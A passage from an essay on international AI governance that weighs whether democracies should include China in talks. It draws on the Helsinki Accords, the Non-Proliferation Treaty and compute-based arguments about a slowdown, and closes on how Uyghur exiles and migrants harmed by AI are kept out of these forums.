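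The Helsinki Accords are an awkward precedent for dividing AI governance by subject. Western diplomats obtained Soviet promises on human rights because they negotiated them in the same package as acceptance of Europe's postwar borders, which the Soviet Union badly wanted. If democratic governments discuss pathogens with China but surveillance only among themselves, China never has to make concessions on surveillance, and an agreement on biological weapons would give Chinese dissidents little they could use.

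That is a real drawback, but the alternative may not be available. To repeat the Helsinki bargain, the United States would have to offer China something it wants, most obviously chips, in return for limits on surveillance. The current American government shows no interest in such a trade. Many supporters of human rights would also oppose it, because China could use the chips for surveillance.

### Lost wording, lost time and rival institutions

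Some people fear that closed states will remove rights from any text they help write. The summit texts only partly support this fear, and the agreement China sponsored in Shanghai supports it more. A separate text among like-minded states, such as the Council of Europe's convention, protects the wording on rights, but only for people whose governments were already the most likely to respect it.

Another objection is that talks help a rival catch up. Leavy (2026) raised it against Amodei's proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection applies to agreements that slow one side down, but discussing testing methods or setting up a hotline for accidents doesn't delay anyone's next model.

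Even a slowdown may set the United States back less than opponents assume. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, the pace of research depends more on computing power, so the United States could slow down and later catch up. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not, or if export controls failed. The reliance on export controls creates a conflict between two of the positions, slowdown and inclusion. The United States could catch up partly because the controls keep China from buying the chips, but those controls are what China complains about most in the talks that inclusion depends on.

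Excluding states also has drawbacks if they build institutions elsewhere. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules are legitimate only if those who must obey them helped write them. It notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system served rivals as well as friends. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames aggressive American policy for setting back a global framework on AI safety.

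The nuclear comparison is a good one, but it supports only a rather narrow kind of inclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and most other countries joined after the two rivals had settled its main terms. The treaty also let five states keep their nuclear weapons. A similar AI agreement might start with the United States and China and leave countries such as Brazil or Kenya to accept the result, which is not what supporters of the UN have in mind.

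Beijing complains of "exclusive groups", but it might have founded its organisation in Shanghai even without them, and many members joined for access to AI. If a forum of like-minded countries offers outsiders nothing useful, they will join one that does, which is why Amodei's plan includes benefits as well as threats.

On balance, shared values seem a poor condition for joining talks about accidents, pathogens and the testing of frontier models, because a shared interest is enough for those talks and an accident may happen in a country that was left out. They are a sensible condition for helping to write rules on surveillance or elections, because a government that opposes the rules' purpose can weaken them. Access to chips or sensitive test results is a separate question, and should depend more on a closed state's conduct and the available checks than on its stated values.

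### The people who are not in the room

The people with the most direct experience of AI-assisted repression rarely take part in these forums. Amodei writes that Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's use of AI and "have no voice" in its actions. Chinese diplomats say they speak for them. Neither has a way of asking them what they want, and their answers would surely differ. A Uyghur family with a relative in detention may want foreign governments to break off contact, while an engineer in Shenzhen may care more about whether an American strategy of "military superiority" makes war more likely.

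Exiles can speak more freely, but closed states try to keep them out. In April 2017 UN security guards removed Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist with German citizenship, from a forum on indigenous peoples at UN headquarters. Wu Hongbo, the Chinese diplomat who then ran the UN department responsible for the forum, later said on state television that he had ordered the removal.

Democracies don't reliably invite the people their own AI systems harm to governance dialogues either. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that the United States has used AI to control immigration and to predict which defendants will reoffend. A migrant wrongly flagged by such a system is about as unlikely to attend an AI summit as a prisoner in Xinjiang, although the migrant can sue and a newspaper can print her story.

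If the United States insisted on including Uyghur exiles in its talks with China on AI accidents, China would almost certainly walk out. Forums of like-minded states don't have this reason to exclude exiles. They could give exiles and affected groups a regular place and hear their evidence about how governments use AI. A democracy could publish that evidence while also seeking talks with China on pathogens, and would find out fairly quickly whether China valued the talks enough to continue them.
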